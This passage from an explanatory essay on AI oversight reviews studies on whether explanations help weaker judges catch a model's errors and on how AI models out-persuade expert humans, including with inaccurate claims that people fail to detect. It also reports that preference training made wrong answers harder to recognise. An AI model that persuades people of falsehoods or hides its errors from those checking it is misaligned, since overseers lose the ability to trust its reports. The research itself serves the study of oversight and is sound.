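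These figures are better evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap grows than of how often it would succeed in a real system. All the players were models from 2025 or earlier, and the opponents misbehaved because they were instructed to. Some of the hidden faults in the programs would also have been obvious to a person.

### Whether explanations reveal errors

A less capable judge could still do well if a wrong answer came with an explanation that exposed the mistake. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers with the model's reasoning and eight without it. They were right 80.9% of the time with the reasoning and 83.6% without it. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, so it is not good evidence that explanations do harm, but there was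 no sign that they helped.

Explanations seemed to help models acting as judges much more, but they apparently replaced reasoning that the models could do themselves. When the models had to respond immediately, explanations raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%, but they reached 85.0% without an explanation if they could first reason briefly.

Zhu and colleagues used AI models as judges in their larger tests, which covered mathematics and general knowledge. To measure how well explanations reveal errors, they sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a judge could tell without the explanation. They then averaged the judges' accuracy across the groups, so a judge that accepted every answer would score only 50%, however often the answers were right.

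The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. Training a model to produce the responses that raters prefer could have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues looked at Tulu3.1-8B's wrong answers to school arithmetic problems, focusing on those that judges had failed to recognise as wrong without an explanation. Judges who saw an explanation recognised 71.7% of such answers before this training, but only 60.2% afterwards.

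Readers may still be better off with the stronger model. For example, if a model is wrong 20% of the time and readers catch 70% of its errors, they accept a wrong answer 6% of the time. If a better model is wrong 5% of the time and readers catch only half of its errors, they accept a wrong answer only 2.5% of the time. But their approval would then add less to the evidence from the model's record.

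Rewriting explanations in a clearer style did not reliably help. Nor did making them sound less certain when the model was less confident, because the models often did not know when they were wrong. Two methods that added outside information worked better:

- For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out disagreements. This raised the score by 2.4 to 8.3 percentage points.
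- For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the errors in the text. This raised the score by 2.6 to 8.6 points.

Each method was tested on three small models, and the second depends on having a stronger, trustworthy checker. A hospital with such a checker might as well use it to check the report directly.

### Why a convinced judge is weak evidence

The judges in most of these trials were trying to find the right answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how easily AI systems can change people's minds. The researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or a model, and rated their agreement again.

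Models changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still led by 4.1 points after debaters practised against the AI system and saw what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, a model was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

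The advantage seems to come from how much the models write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The groups of persuaders that made more factual claims per conversation changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

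Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relationship.

Being convinced is evidence for a claim only if true claims convince people more often than false ones do. If a model can convince the manager of false claims nearly as often as true ones, being convinced should hardly change how likely she thinks a claim is. A more persuasive model could narrow that difference further, making her conviction even weaker evidence.

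These experiments do not show that a debate would mislead its judge, because they had no opposing debater, most of the policy questions had no agreed answer, and nobody asked participants to verify what they read. The effect on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, though this would help a hospital only if it could wait that long before deciding.

The hospital could instead test how well its managers resist a persuasive case. It could plant known errors in some old reports, have a model defend every report, and count how often managers reject the faulty ones and accept the sound ones. Comparing their verdicts with and without the model's defence would show whether the defence helps them. The results would apply only to errors like those someone had thought to plant.
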